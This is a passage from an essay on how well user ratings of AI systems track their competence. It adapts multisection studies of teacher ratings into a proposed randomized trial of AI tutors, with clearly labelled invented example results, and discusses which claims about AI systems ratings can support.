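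Users may also know too little to judge an AI system's answers. People often ask a chatbot about a subject because they don't understand it. As systems improve, their remaining mistakes may be harder to spot, so user ratings could become less informative. Replacing users with experts would help only where the experts judge accurately. The surgeons who judged gastric bypass operations did, but many observers of maths lessons did not.

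Finally, rare harms barely affect ratings. Suppose that one answer in 10,000 is dangerous and every user who receives one gives it a thumbs-down. The system's approval falls by 0.01 percentage points, which nobody would notice. Experts would have to check about 30,000 randomly chosen answers, and find none dangerous, to be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 10,000. Reading the answers that users complain about takes less work and will find some problems, but only those that users recognise.

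User ratings are even less likely to reflect delayed harms, because users rate the answer before the harm appears. A student rates homework help before she takes the exam, and someone who follows bad advice about chest pain may never return to rate it.

### A multisection study for AI systems

Researchers could find out how well ratings track competence by adapting the multisection study, with AI systems in place of teachers and groups of users in place of sections. The design below uses maths tutoring, where a fair test is easy to set.

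The researchers would recruit several thousand students, test what they already knew, and randomly assign each to one of many AI tutors for a term. Another group would study without AI, so that the researchers could tell whether the tutors helped at all. At the end of the term, before the exam, the researchers would ask every student assigned a tutor to rate it, including those who had stopped using it.

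Every student would then take the same exam without AI, and markers would not know which tutor each student had used. Some months later, the students would take a second test without AI, or the researchers would collect their marks in the next course. The researchers could also ask students to rate their tutor again then, to see whether ratings are more accurate in hindsight.

For each system, the researchers would calculate the average rating and the average result on each test, allowing for what students knew at the start. These invented results show how the analysis would work with five systems.

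| System | Mean rating (1–5) | Unaided exam | Later test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.6 | 61 | 58 |
| B | 3.8 | 58 | 55 |
| C | 4.0 | 63 | 57 |
| D | 4.2 | 60 | 51 |
| E | 4.4 | 63 | 54 |
| No AI | – | 60 | 55 |

Across the five systems, ratings correlate at 0.45 with exam scores and at −0.69 with scores on the later test. System A had the lowest rating and the best result on the later test. A school that looked only at ratings and the exam would choose system E, whose students scored three marks higher than students without AI on the exam but one mark lower on the later test.

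Five systems are far too few, and neither correlation here would differ significantly from zero. The smallest multisection studies also had too few sections. With 80 systems, an observed correlation of 0.30 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.09 to 0.49, which would rule out zero but not a weak relationship. The researchers wouldn't need 80 commercial products, because they would be testing the ratings, not the products. They could include older models, smaller models, and the same model with different instructions, such as to give hints or full answers. Variants of one model tend to resemble each other, so the analysis would have to account for that similarity.

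The correlation also depends on which systems are included. Adding some very bad tutors would raise it by widening the range of quality, but the higher figure would not apply to a school choosing between two good ones. The researchers should therefore also report the correlation among the leading systems alone.

Each system would need enough students to give a stable average. Suppose the true differences between tutors have a standard deviation one tenth as large as that between students. With 200 students per system, the average exam results would have a reliability of about 0.67. Adjusting for an initial test that predicted half the variation in students' marks would raise this to about 0.80. Eighty systems would then require 16,000 students, plus those without AI. That is a large trial for a university but not for a company with millions of users.

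AI companies have an interest in the answer, as the sellers of rating forms did. An independent team should run the study, publish its plan in advance and report every system and every rating question. Otherwise a company could test ten questions and publicise the one that happened to predict exam results.

Other fields would need a substitute for the exam. Researchers can't ethically send sick people to a chatbot they expect to be bad. But they could give healthy volunteers a scripted illness, as in the studies with actors posing as patients, and have each volunteer consult a randomly chosen chatbot and decide what to do. They could then compare that decision with the one doctors had agreed was right beforehand. For legal advice or software, experts could audit a random sample of the work without knowing its source, and a follow-up could count the faults that appeared over the next year.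 For software, the follow-up should also measure the time colleagues spent on reviews and repairs.

The study would produce a separate validity figure for each field and each outcome, because a single figure for "user ratings of AI" would hide the differences between them. Ratings might correlate at 0.6 with the quality of short programs that users can run, but at only 0.1 with the accuracy of medical advice. The higher-rated of two systems would then be the better one about 70% of the time for short programs and about 53% of the time for medical advice.

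A good figure for the validity of user ratings would provide part of the argument that a safety case needs to link ratings to competence. But the figure would not stay accurate indefinitely, and Feakins and colleagues stress that a safety case has to cover a system's whole life, from development until it goes out of use. If a company started training on the ratings or changed how its systems wrote, it would have to measure the ratings' validity again.

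The design has weaknesses that money alone won't fix. Students assigned to a strict tutor may secretly use another chatbot at home, which would make the tutors' results look more alike. Students who dislike their tutor may drop out before the exam. As with teachers, an exam also wouldn't measure benefits such as greater interest in the subject.

### Which claims can ratings support?

Some claims about an AI system concern the user's own experience, and for these, ratings are direct evidence.

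| Claim | What user ratings contribute | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The system is clear and easy to use | Direct evidence | Raters who resemble the intended users |
| It treats users with respect | Direct evidence | Separate results for smaller groups, whose complaints an average can hide |
| It has a particular fault | A report of when and where the fault occurred | Staff who can reproduce it |
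| It is more competent than another system | Weak evidence, unless researchers have measured validity in that field | Random assignment and an unaided test or expert audit |
| People are better off for using it | Very little | A comparison group without AI and a later follow-up |
| It rarely causes serious harm | Almost nothing | Large audits, deliberate attempts to make it fail, and records of incidents |

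The weight user ratings can carry depends largely on what users are asked. Woodzicka, Greer and colleagues (2025), in *One piece of the puzzle*, describe students' views as a useful part of the evidence about teaching, because students observe a teacher for longer than anyone else does, but warn that the quality of the information depends heavily on what the form asks. A thumbs-up button barely specifies what to rate, so a user who presses it may mean that the answer was correct, polite or fast. Users can answer narrower questions, such as "Did the code run?" or "Did the assistant answer the question you asked?", from what they saw.

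Low ratings can also help identify what to examine more closely. Esarey and Valdes suggest using student ratings as an inexpensive way to select teachers for a thorough review, without treating selection as a punishment. They would add a random sample of highly rated teachers, since some of those will be bad. An AI company could likewise send experts every answer that users marked as wrong, along with a random sample of answers that users liked. Only the second group would include mistakes that users liked.
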